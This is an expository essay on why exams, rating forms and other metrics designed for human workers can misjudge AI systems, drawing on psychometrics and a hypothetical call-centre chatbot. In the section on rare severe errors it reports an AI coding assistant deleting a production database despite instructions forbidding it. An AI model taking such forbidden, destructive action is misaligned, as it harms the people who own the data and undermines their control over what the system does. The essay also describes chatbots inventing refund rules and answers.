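# Validity problems in scoring AI systems with metrics built for human workers

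## Work metrics, validity and the ways AI systems fail

A work metric is a measure originally designed to judge human workers or candidates, such as a licence exam, a supervisor's rating form, a count of finished jobs or a crash rate. Employers, regulators and researchers now use these metrics to score AI systems, partly because they already exist and partly because they allow a direct comparison with the people who do the work today. That comparison can mislead because a metric made for people covers only some of what matters in a job, and often leaves out what an employer could take for granted in any competent person.

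In a hypothetical call centre, supervisors give each recorded call a mark out of five for courtesy, for speed and for resolution, meaning that the caller hung up with an answer and did not ring back. The form has no item for making up company policy. It works well enough for human clerks, because a clerk who does not know whether a ticket is refundable looks it up, asks a colleague or promises to ring back. Few clerks would invent refund rules, and those who did would soon be dismissed. The company then uses the same form to score a chatbot, which is polite and answers at once but gives the caller a nonexistent refund rule in two calls out of a hundred. Those calls score well, and the invented rule even raises the marks for speed and resolution, because the caller quickly gets a clear answer and hangs up content. The chatbot therefore scores higher than the clerks despite these errors.

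### Five families of work metric

Personnel research began early in the twentieth century, when employers had high accident rates and high staff turnover. It has since produced many measures of job performance, but none that serves as a standard for checking the others. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, concluded that all of them have drawbacks and that the right choice depends on what the organisation wants the measure for. The measures now applied to AI systems fall into roughly five groups.

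| Family | Examples for people | Decision about a person | Version for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry exams | Medical licence exam, driving test, hiring test | Whether to let someone practise or start the job | Share of exam questions that a model answers correctly |
| Rating forms | Supervisor's scorecard, quality form for clinical notes | Pay, promotion, feedback, training | The same form, applied to the system's output |
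| Expert preference | Auditions, portfolios, prize juries | Whom to hire or commission | Win rate: the share of blind comparisons in which judges prefer the system's work to a person's (some reports add ties) |
| Output counts | Calls handled, sales made | Bonuses, staffing, layoffs | Calls or tasks that the system completes |
| Incident rates | Crashes per mile, complaints | Insurance, retraining, loss of a licence | The same rate for a fleet or a service in use |

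The decisions differ more than the table can show. A licence exam sets a minimum standard. Its purpose, as Raymond explains in a text on credentialing exams, is to protect the public, and it is a poor guide to which of two successful candidates is better. Expert preference ranks two pieces of work but sets no minimum standard, since judges can prefer the better of two bad reports. Each family of metrics also has familiar weaknesses when used on human workers. Gottfredson recounts the standard complaints that supervisors' ratings are subjective and that production or sales records capture only part of the job and vary with working conditions the worker cannot control.

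### What validity means

Nobody can directly observe clinical competence or good customer service. Psychologists call a hidden quality like this a construct, and a test or form is an attempt to measure it through something visible. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score. Validity therefore applies to a particular interpretation and use, not to the test itself. A call centre may have good evidence that its scorecard identifies the clerks who deserve a bonus, but it would need separate evidence to use the same scorecard to decide whether a chatbot can answer callers unsupervised.

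*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of validity in language model benchmarks, distinguishes several kinds of such evidence, including whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the construct and whether scores predict later performance. The scorecard clearly does not cover all the important aspects. Only testing can show whether it still predicts good service, and it might do so for clerks but not for chatbots.

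The part of real job performance that a metric leaves out is called criterion deficiency. The term goes back to work by Brogden and Taylor in 1950, according to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) from SIOP, the American society for psychologists who study work. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the example of grades in military training, which rest mostly on written tests and so can miss skill with equipment that the job depends on. The grades may also reward verbal ability more than the job does, which is the opposite fault, criterion contamination. The call centre's resolution mark has both faults, since it does not measure whether an answer is true and it rewards a fluent invention.

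Deficiency alone is a weak objection to a metric, because every real metric is deficient. The National Research Council uses the psychologist Robert Thorndike's idea of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of a selection or training programme, to show that practical measures only approximate that goal. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*, employers cannot list everything that makes a good administrative assistant, let alone measure it, so they settle for what seems most important and is easiest to measure.

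Leaving a quality out of a metric often does no harm when the metric is used to score people, for two reasons. First, the quality may hardly vary. Almost no clerk invents refund rules, so nearly everyone would get full marks on an item that checked for it. Second, the quality may correlate with those the metric does measure. A clerk careless enough to make things up is probably also slow to close calls and rude to callers. These reasons depend on facts about human workers that need not hold for a chatbot, which can be courteous, fast and wrong about refunds in the same call.

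### Noise and blindness

A noisy metric gives different scores to work of the same quality. A metric cannot detect a failure mode (a distinct way in which a worker or system goes wrong) if its scores stay the same however often that failure happens. These two defects need different remedies.

Noise is common in measures of people. US Marine riflemen took hands-on tests of their job tasks twice, and the National Research Council reproduces the reliability figures. A reliability of 1 would mean that the second test reproduced the differences between the men exactly. The values ranged from .73 for land navigation down to .17 for an advanced task with the squad automatic weapon. Averaging more measurements reduces the effect of noise. If the errors on separate calls are independent, the uncertainty in a clerk's average mark shrinks with the square root of the number of calls, so an average over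 a hundred calls is ten times as precise as the mark for one call.

Scoring more calls doesn't help a metric detect a failure it doesn't measure. If the total score is a weighted sum of items and invented policy has a weight of zero, it contributes nothing to the score, however many calls are scored. Scoring more calls may even make things worse, because it produces a very stable figure that looks trustworthy. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. A metric that ignores invented policy is a clear example, since it can be highly reliable without being valid.

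Some metrics also detect a failure only in part. An exam marked right or wrong counts an invented answer as an error, but it gives the same zero to a candidate who writes "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. A doctor who admits not knowing a dose is a very different colleague from one who invents it. On the exam, though, a candidate who invents answers scores higher than one who abstains, because some guesses turn out right.

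### Five failure modes

Confabulation, which many sources call hallucination, means stating invented content as fact with no sign of doubt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All were wrong. The researchers remark that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context.

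*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. The researchers asked five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". This figure may overstate the problem because the coding did not count "likely" as a hedge, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic. Still, hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, so it gives readers little help in spotting errors. The researchers ran the models with reasoning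 switched off or at its lowest setting, and stronger configurations may do better.

Employers seldom test people for confabulation because a person who invents a rule usually knows they are inventing it, and the risk of being caught deters them. People do bluff when it benefits them. Kalai and colleagues point out that people guess more in exams than in everyday life, so an exam is a poor test of how a candidate behaves when ignorance has consequences.

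Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that a competent person would hardly notice. It often appears under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those a system was trained or tested on. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment she ran with Martha Lewis on letter puzzles, such as what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. When they shuffled some letters of the alphabet and spelled out the new order, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time, now several generations old, did substantially worse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. Sensitivity to rewording varied considerably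 among 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with modest improvement in the newest. Oddly, most of the same models coped well with deliberately broken tools.

Examiners assume that someone who can handle a request to "cancel my subscription" can also handle "end my plan", so they don't repeat a question in different words to check. This assumption is imperfect for people too, who sometimes reach a right answer for a wrong reason and would fail on a variant of the question. In another of Mitchell's studies, on visual puzzles, people stated the intended rule for about 90% of the puzzles they solved, compared with about 70% for the AI models.

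Inconsistency between identical attempts is a separate problem, because the task does not change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier paper from Kalai's group, describes an open-source model that was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent performs. They run each task five times, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If one agent always completes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while another has an 80% chance on every task, both have an average success rate of 80%. But the first scores 1 for consistency and the second about 0.36. A manager could keep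 the first agent away from the two tasks it always fails, but couldn't do the same with the second, because it might fail at any of them.

An employer can hardly run this test on people, because a person remembers the first attempt and so the second is not identical. Employers also tend to assume that skill is stable. The riflemen's results suggest that it is less stable than employers assume, but test-retest reliability can also be low when the people tested differ little in skill, so those figures do not directly give an individual's odds of success.

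Averages hide rare but severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. An ordinary success rate counts a deleted database and a misformatted date as one failure each. Small tests may also miss severe errors entirely. An error that occurs once in a thousand independent tasks has an 82% chance of never appearing in a test of 200.

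One remedy is severity weighting, which counts errors by the harm they could do as well as by their number. The results depend heavily on the weights. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the rate of rule violations by their average severity, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores the same as one with high-severity violations in 1%, though few employers would consider them equal. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate limit. They also found markedly fewer violations in recent models.

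Employers rarely test whether people will do something catastrophic, because they cannot stage such acts and they expect an adult to know that deleting the customer records is worse than a typing error. People still cause disasters, often by failing to act. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that human errors in safety-critical work are mostly steps missed because of fatigue and limited attention, while AI errors are more often false alarms, which waste time but do little other harm. That is plausible for a system that advises or audits, but less so for an agent that can delete the database itself.

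Correlated errors are errors that many copies of a system all make because they share the same model. A hundred clerks have somewhat different gaps in their knowledge, so a caller who doubts one can ring back and reach another, but a hundred copies of a chatbot may all have the same gap. Different models can share gaps too, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Tests of individual workers can't detect this correlation because it is a property of the group. Groups of people can also make correlated errors, for instance when a whole office learned the job from the same faulty manual.

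### When a score carries over

Evidence is needed on when a good score on a work metric supports the same conclusion about an AI system as about a person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, are sceptical. They compare giving a language model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may well display a number even though the arm has no heartbeat. They mainly dispute the claim that a model has a human trait such as intelligence, which an employer often does not need to establish. The call centre needs to know whether a high score predicts good service, not whether its chatbot is competent in the human sense.

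That forecast carries over only if the items on the metric work the same way for both groups, a condition related to what psychologists call measurement invariance. The failures missing from the metric must also be about as rare and mild in the system as in competent people, unless another check catches them. To check this in the invented call centre, somebody would have to compare a large sample of the chatbot's answers with the actual refund rules. They would have to do the same with the clerks' answers, because nobody has ever checked how often the clerks get the rules wrong.

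## What testing theory says about moving a measure from people to machines

Test developers usually remove many of the items that nearly everyone gets right. The gaps in a work metric are therefore partly predictable, because many of them are in areas where human workers are most alike.

### How item selection leaves things out

Test developers first define the construct and the population they want to measure. They write items (questions or tasks that should depend on the construct) and try them on a sample from that population. They keep the items that separate strong candidates from weak ones, revise or drop the rest, and repeat the trial. Sühr and colleagues, who oppose giving human tests to AI systems, describe these steps for a personality questionnaire made for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Careful developers also check the surviving items on new respondents, because some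 will have looked good in the first sample by luck.

Suppose a right answer to an item scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a proportion *p* of candidates get it right. The item's variance, which measures how much candidates differ on it, is *p*(1 − *p*). The table below shows how quickly an item gets worse at separating people as it gets easier. The last column gives the best case, in which every candidate who fails the item is in the weaker half of the sample.

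| Share who pass | Variance *p*(1 − *p*) | Largest possible gap in pass rate between the stronger and weaker halves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 points |
| 80% | 0.16 | 40 points |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 10 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 points |

An item that everyone passes adds one mark to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. Its correlation with the total score is undefined because scores on the item don't vary. Test developers who want to rank candidates drop such items to save testing time.

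The finished exam then doesn't measure the things that every candidate in the trial got right. An AI system may get some of them wrong 5% of the time. If a working day includes 40 tasks that any competent person would get right, and the system makes independent errors on them at that rate, it has only a 13% chance of getting through the day without an error, and its exam score would not reflect this problem.

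Test developers don't always drop easy items. A licensing board may keep one because the exam has to cover knowledge the job requires. But item writers also leave some questions out before any trial, because they don't think to test for behaviour they wouldn't expect from a person, such as an accountant inventing an invoice.

### Davis's four cautions

The computer scientist Ernest Davis observes in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a 2021 OECD chapter, that exams for people almost never test basic common sense, because examiners can assume it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives a similar example about a vision system trained to recognise pedestrians. The system may distinguish a person from a street sign, but its developers cannot expect it to know what the sign says, as they could expect of a driver.

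Davis gives four reasons for caution when an AI system does well on a test made for people:

- People and AI systems find different things hard, so the careful grading of questions by difficulty does not carry over. A program might explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York school exam, and yet fail on whether you can fold a watermelon.
- AI systems can be extremely sensitive to changes in format that people would ignore or not even see.
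- Exams take important human abilities for granted. Davis's main example is abstention. No test, he writes, rewards a candidate for answering "I don't know", and at most the scoring removes the average gain from random guessing.
- AI systems sometimes make grotesque errors. If these are rare but catastrophic, a controlled test may miss them and they will first appear in use.

His examples are now out of date. Many come from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When given a story about someone who stirs lemonade with a cigarette, it continued with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. When asked for a love story, it ended by repeating "and dinner and drinks" 55 times. It failed one test only because of an extra space at the end of a line, which a reader would not see. Current models write long, coherent text, and it would be wrong to judge them by these failures.

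The age of the examples affects some cautions more than others. Brittleness and grotesque errors are properties of particular systems, so researchers have to measure them again in each generation. Exams give no credit for abstaining however good the model is, though a model that knows more will have fewer occasions to abstain.

Davis allows that such systems may still be useful, because an employer can keep a system within its area of competence, control its inputs and catch its worst errors. He also points out that a new technology often changes how the whole job works, in which case its score on a test of the old job may be a poor measure of its usefulness.

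### What surrounds a licence exam

A licence exam can leave much untested because it is usually one check among several. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe the typical American requirements as a course of education, supervised experience and one or more exams. By the time a medical student takes the last exam, teachers and supervisors have watched them for years. A student who made up laboratory results would probably have been caught long before then.

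A language model's score on the same exam may be accurate, but the model has not completed the supervised years that made a human score meaningful. The earlier stages also affect which items stay on the exam. When developers calculate the share of candidates who pass an item, those candidates have usually completed the required training. Nearly all of them will pass an item on something that every training programme teaches thoroughly, so the item will look useless for ranking them.

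This objection does not apply equally to every credential. Margolis and colleagues note that many certifications have no education or experience requirement, so the exam is already more or less the only check on candidates. The same chapter notes that training schools have an incentive to keep students who pay tuition, which is why some practitioners and policy makers insist on an independent test of graduates. A company that sells an AI system has a similar conflict of interest, so an outside exam is useful there too, provided the employer also finds a substitute for supervised experience, such as a trial period in which staff check every answer.

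### From a correlation to an argument

Psychologists once thought of validity as a single number. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, from 1900 to 1950 they judged a test by how well its scores predicted a criterion, meaning some other measure of the quality in question. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained what to do when no available criterion is good enough.

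Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation and a description of the study are enough to judge the test as a predictor of sweating. If a researcher says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, other explanations become possible, such as academic ambition, and the researcher needs more evidence. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition as the explanation. They call the web of expected relations around a construct, such as proneness to anxiety, its nomological network.

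Psychologists defined constructs as attributes of people, and the networks of relations they have since built around those constructs rest largely on findings about people. Anyone who applies the same construct to a machine has to show that those relations hold there too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, describe one that probably doesn't. Psychologists treat processing speed as a sign of intelligence in people, but smaller language models usually run faster than larger ones, and nobody would call them more intelligent for that reason.

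In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick rejected the division of validity into separate types and proposed one unified concept. He named two main threats to validity, which are close to criterion deficiency and criterion contamination: a test may cover too little of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of validity. This matters for AI systems because a high score often changes the conditions of work. If a call centre dismisses its supervisors after its chatbot does well on the scorecard, nobody remains to catch the errors that the scorecard cannot detect.

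Not everyone accepts such a broad concept of validity. According to Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, no definition satisfies all sides of the debate. The definition that AERA, APA and NCME adopt is enough here. It ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so evidence about newly qualified doctors does not by itself support a claim about a model with the same score.

Michael Kane's framework, which Margolis and colleagues apply to licensing, is helpful for finding where such a claim breaks down. Kane treats validation as an argument with several steps, and each step needs its own support. For a model that passes a medical exam, the steps look like this:

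1. Scoring: the marks correctly record which answers were right. This usually carries over to a machine without difficulty.
2. Generalisation: the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. Brittleness makes this less certain for a model, as does the possibility that it saw the questions in training.
3. Extrapolation: someone who does well on such questions will do well with patients. For people this step relies heavily on their supervised training.
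4. Decision: the candidate should be allowed to practise. This depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do and on who would catch them.

Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks objects mainly to extrapolation. In his view, when a person performs a sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume that they can do many others, but we can't reasonably assume this of a machine that performs the same task.

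### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists check their tests against measures of job performance, and they call the lack of a sound measure the criterion problem. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist whose ratings serve as the criterion for a test of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test involves counting dots in a drawing, which may be no worse a sample of the trait than straightening a blotter. So when a test and its criterion disagree, the criterion may be at fault.

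Agreement between two measures can also mislead, because it cannot reveal a failure that both leave out, however large the study is. Suppose the call centre from the earlier example gives its clerks a written exam and finds that exam scores correlate well with supervisors' marks, but neither measure covers invented refund rules. The company could repeat the study on chatbots and find an equally good correlation without learning whether the chatbots invent refund rules.

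Cronbach and Meehl describe how a new measure can replace the one it was first checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It became the better measure because it was more consistent and fitted into a physical theory. In the same way, an employer might begin with supervisors' marks, add an audit that checks answers against the actual policy, and come to trust the audit more where the two conflict.

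Many measures of people have not been shown to meet the standard that critics demand for machines. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test construct validity quantitatively, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown even for people.

### Measurement invariance

When psychologists want to use one test on two groups, they ask whether it works the same way in both. The usual formal definition comes from William Meredith's work in 1993, and Sühr and colleagues build their argument on it. Let *X* be the score on a test or item, *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) the hidden level of the construct, and *g* the group. The measure is invariant if, for every level *y* of the construct and every group,

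*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of scores. In words, among candidates with the same level of the construct, knowing which group they belong to tells you nothing more about their scores. The groups may still differ on average, provided the difference comes from the construct.

Researchers cannot observe *ξ*, so they test the condition through a model of how it produces the scores. The common linear version, for item *i*, is

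*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *α* is the item's baseline, *λ* is its loading (how far the score moves when the construct moves by one unit), and *ε* is noise. If the estimates of these quantities differ between the groups by more than chance allows, researchers reject invariance. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings. Under it, researchers can compare how the construct relates to other things within each group, but they cannot say which group has more of it.

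The same courtesy mark on a call-centre form can reflect different quality of service for clerks and chatbots. Suppose *ξ* is the true quality of service, from 0 to 5. For clerks the expected courtesy mark is 1 + 0.8*ξ*, because good clerks tend to be polite and bad ones curt. For chatbots it is 4.5 + 0.1*ξ*, because they are polite whatever they say. At a poor quality level of 2, the expected mark is 2.6 for a clerk and 4.7 for a chatbot. Using courtesy as evidence of good service would therefore badly overrate the chatbot.

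### Sühr and colleagues' case against human tests

The argument, as revised in May 2026, is that developers fit a test to a particular population by using answers from a human sample to choose its items and interpret its scores. A language model does not belong to that population, so the items may relate differently to the construct they are meant to measure. The construct itself may also fail to transfer. Psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear what would correspond to these in a language model.

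Similar scores don't show that a model has a personality, because they are too easy to obtain. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five main personality traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personality tests usually include reversed items, for which agreement lowers the score. A respondent who picks "agree a little" every time gets 4 on normal items and 2 on reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3, which is within the range of those human averages. A good test of the claim that a model has a personality is one the claim could easily fail.

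Sühr and colleagues therefore compare loadings. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and "finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness and little else. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, in this case 36%. When the researchers gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%. The item's loading did not reach the conventional threshold of 0.3 on any trait. The item may mean something different to the model, or open-mindedness may not be a useful way to describe the model's answers. The researchers argue that in either case the item can't be used to measure the model's personality.

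The experiment also provided a small example of the rule about variance. The researchers had to leave 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items out of the analysis because GPT-4 answered each one the same way every time.

This evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a personality questionnaire and an old model, and the results might differ for a medical exam with right answers. The sample is also a problem, because the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure comes from differences between 100 runs of one model. Testing one clerk on a hundred days would show how that clerk's mood varies, but it might not show much about how clerks differ from one another. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different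 characters, did not produce invariance either.

The alternative is to sample many models. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500, but many derive from a few originals, so far fewer are independent. Developers also train models to different degrees on different subjects. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's average without making it more capable in general. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance even between two language models.

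When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy scores changed a good deal, but their ranking stayed much the same. A test can therefore rank models well even if it poorly predicts how well any of them will do elsewhere. However, this stability has been found among models trained on the same data, so it gives little support to rankings that put people and models on one list.

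### Borrowing the methods

Wang and colleagues warn against giving existing psychological tests to AI systems, but they want researchers to use psychological methods to discover which constructs describe those systems. In one study they cite, a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Another candidate is confabulation, which Wang and colleagues note is common in AI systems but may appear in people only in a small group with neurological conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. A developer who studied only healthy adults would have no reason to include it in a test.

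Wang and colleagues hope that such constructs will predict performance on untested tasks. They suggest that a system that was excellent at communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving could be trusted to do well as a general medical assistant. But their evidence that constructs predict later outcomes comes mostly from people, so this still needs to be tested for AI systems.

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, make the most detailed case for borrowing. They point out that a plain percentage is hard to interpret. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 85.7% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly, but the figure does not reveal whether the remaining errors came from ignorance, momentary lapses or bad questions. They propose item response theory, which estimates the properties of each item along with the ability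 of each candidate. Leaving out lucky guesses, the probability of a right answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the candidate's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

These estimates can help find faulty items. If weaker models do better on an item than stronger ones, its discrimination is negative and the item is probably flawed. In a reading benchmark, the item with the most negative discrimination had an annotation error. The estimates also make adaptive testing possible, in which a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. In one experiment, 50 items chosen from nearly 1,000 ranked systems almost the same way as the full set, with a rank correlation of 90%.

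However, adaptive testing brings back the earlier blind spot because it favours items that carry the most information about ability. In this model, that information is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). If two items have the same discrimination, *a*, one that a system has a 50% chance of passing carries about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of passing. The procedure therefore avoids items on which failures are rare. If strong and weak models fail an item equally often, *a* is close to zero and the item carries almost no information, even when failures are common. This method of selection makes sense for ranking systems, but an employer worried about one particular failure needs many items that test for it. Zhuang and colleagues partly recognise this, saying that robustness, security and bias need evaluation as well as ability.

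They also warn that item properties, such as difficulty, depend on who took the test. People can easily say whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger, but the question has confused language models. This complicates their suggestion that a candidate who passes hard items and fails easy ones may have seen the hard ones beforehand. If the difficulty figures come from human candidates, a model could show the same pattern because different items are hard for it, so the check makes sense only with figures from comparable models.

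Zhuang and colleagues leave open whether human psychometrics will fully apply to AI or whether the field needs a separate "Machine Psychometrics". Their practical position is closer to that of Sühr and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest, since both groups want to use testing methods from psychology. Sühr and colleagues mainly add that the items and constructs must be developed again for machines.

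### When a low score misleads

A score can overstate an AI system's ability, but it can also understate it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers neglect this second error. They use a distinction from linguistics between performance (how well a system does on a task) and competence (its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions). A student may know the material but fail a test because of nerves. Researchers readily allow for this in people, but when a language model fails, they often conclude that it lacks the ability.

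Testing people and machines under different conditions is one source of error. In a study of long, nested sentences, people outperformed language models at matching verbs with their subjects. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

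In a related dispute, Mitchell and Lewis found that older GPT models did much worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the researchers who had first found strong results on such puzzles replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did poorly unless they could run a computer program. If so, the models might have failed at counting rather than at reasoning by analogy. Similarly, a model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps.

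Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success merely because the model uses a different method from people. A model with a general method for addition would be competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be, because it would fail on new sums.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the idea of a fair comparison from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

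- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, while people see no change at all. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to say "dog".
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they can answer only from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.
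- Adapt the task to each. People recognise a fragment of a picture until it shrinks below a critical size, and then suddenly fail. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same sudden drop when the fragments were chosen to suit them.

A fair comparison can also confirm that machines do worse than people. Nine image classifiers learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. None of the three adjustments seemed able to account for this poor performance. The networks predate 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

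In comparisons between people and machines, the human performance needs as much scrutiny as the machine's. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens the validity of such comparisons, because researchers scrutinise the machine's performance much more closely than the human's.

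For an employer, the distinction between performance and competence matters mainly when it points to something that can be changed. If a chatbot gives a caller a false refund rule, it does not help the caller that the chatbot could have answered correctly with more time. But if the chatbot will have that extra time on the job, a test that withholds it will underestimate how well the chatbot will perform. The test should therefore match the conditions of the job, including the tools, instructions and time available.

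### Whether a practical forecast needs invariance

Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks but doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks, only whether the score predicts something useful. Wang and colleagues likewise grant that if the goal is an algorithm that drives safely, testing it only on driving is reasonable.

Suppose the call centre gives a policy exam to 12 versions of its chatbot and checks 2,000 calls handled by each. Versions that score about 90% invent a refund rule in roughly 3% of calls, and this rate falls as scores rise. The company can then use exam scores to choose between similar versions in future. It does not need to know whether the exam measures the same construct in chatbots and clerks, because all its evidence comes from chatbots.

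A manager would make a serious mistake by using evidence from clerks to predict how often a chatbot invents rules. Suppose that clerks who score 90% on the exam invent a rule in 0.2% of calls, while a chatbot with the same score does so in about 3%. A manager who assumed the two rates were equal would expect 4 inventions in 2,000 calls and get about 60. This could happen even with measurement invariance. The exam might measure knowledge of policy equally well in both groups, while the inventions depend on what each does when it doesn't know the answer. The manager needs the relation between score and outcome to be the same in both groups, whereas measurement invariance concerns the relation between construct and score.

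A practical forecast does not require measurement invariance if it rests on evidence from the systems in question. But measurement invariance is necessary to conclude from exam scores that the chatbot knows more about policy than the clerks. In public discussions of AI exam results, people often move from one kind of claim to the other without saying so.

A forecast without a construct is also hard to extend to new situations. Cronbach and Meehl point out that someone predicting behaviour where nobody has yet measured the correlation has to rely on a more general idea of what the test measures. The call centre will face this problem when it introduces a new product or moves its chatbot to a model from another supplier. Its 12 versions may be a poor guide to the replacement, so it would have to check a fresh sample of calls before relying on the exam again.

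## What human factors research says about supervising a different kind of error

An employer who checks a sample of a chatbot's calls has to decide how many to check, which ones, and who should check them. Human factors research, the study of how people perform under real working conditions, provides good answers for human staff. Those answers depend on knowledge of how people make mistakes, and only part of that knowledge applies to AI systems.

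### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned series of actions that fails to achieve its intended outcome. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* explains that his classification depends on whether the plan or its execution was at fault. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person does something else, such as pressing the wrong button. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong because they lack the knowledge or apply a rule that doesn't fit the situation. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds violations, which are deliberate departures from procedure, usually to get the job done faster.

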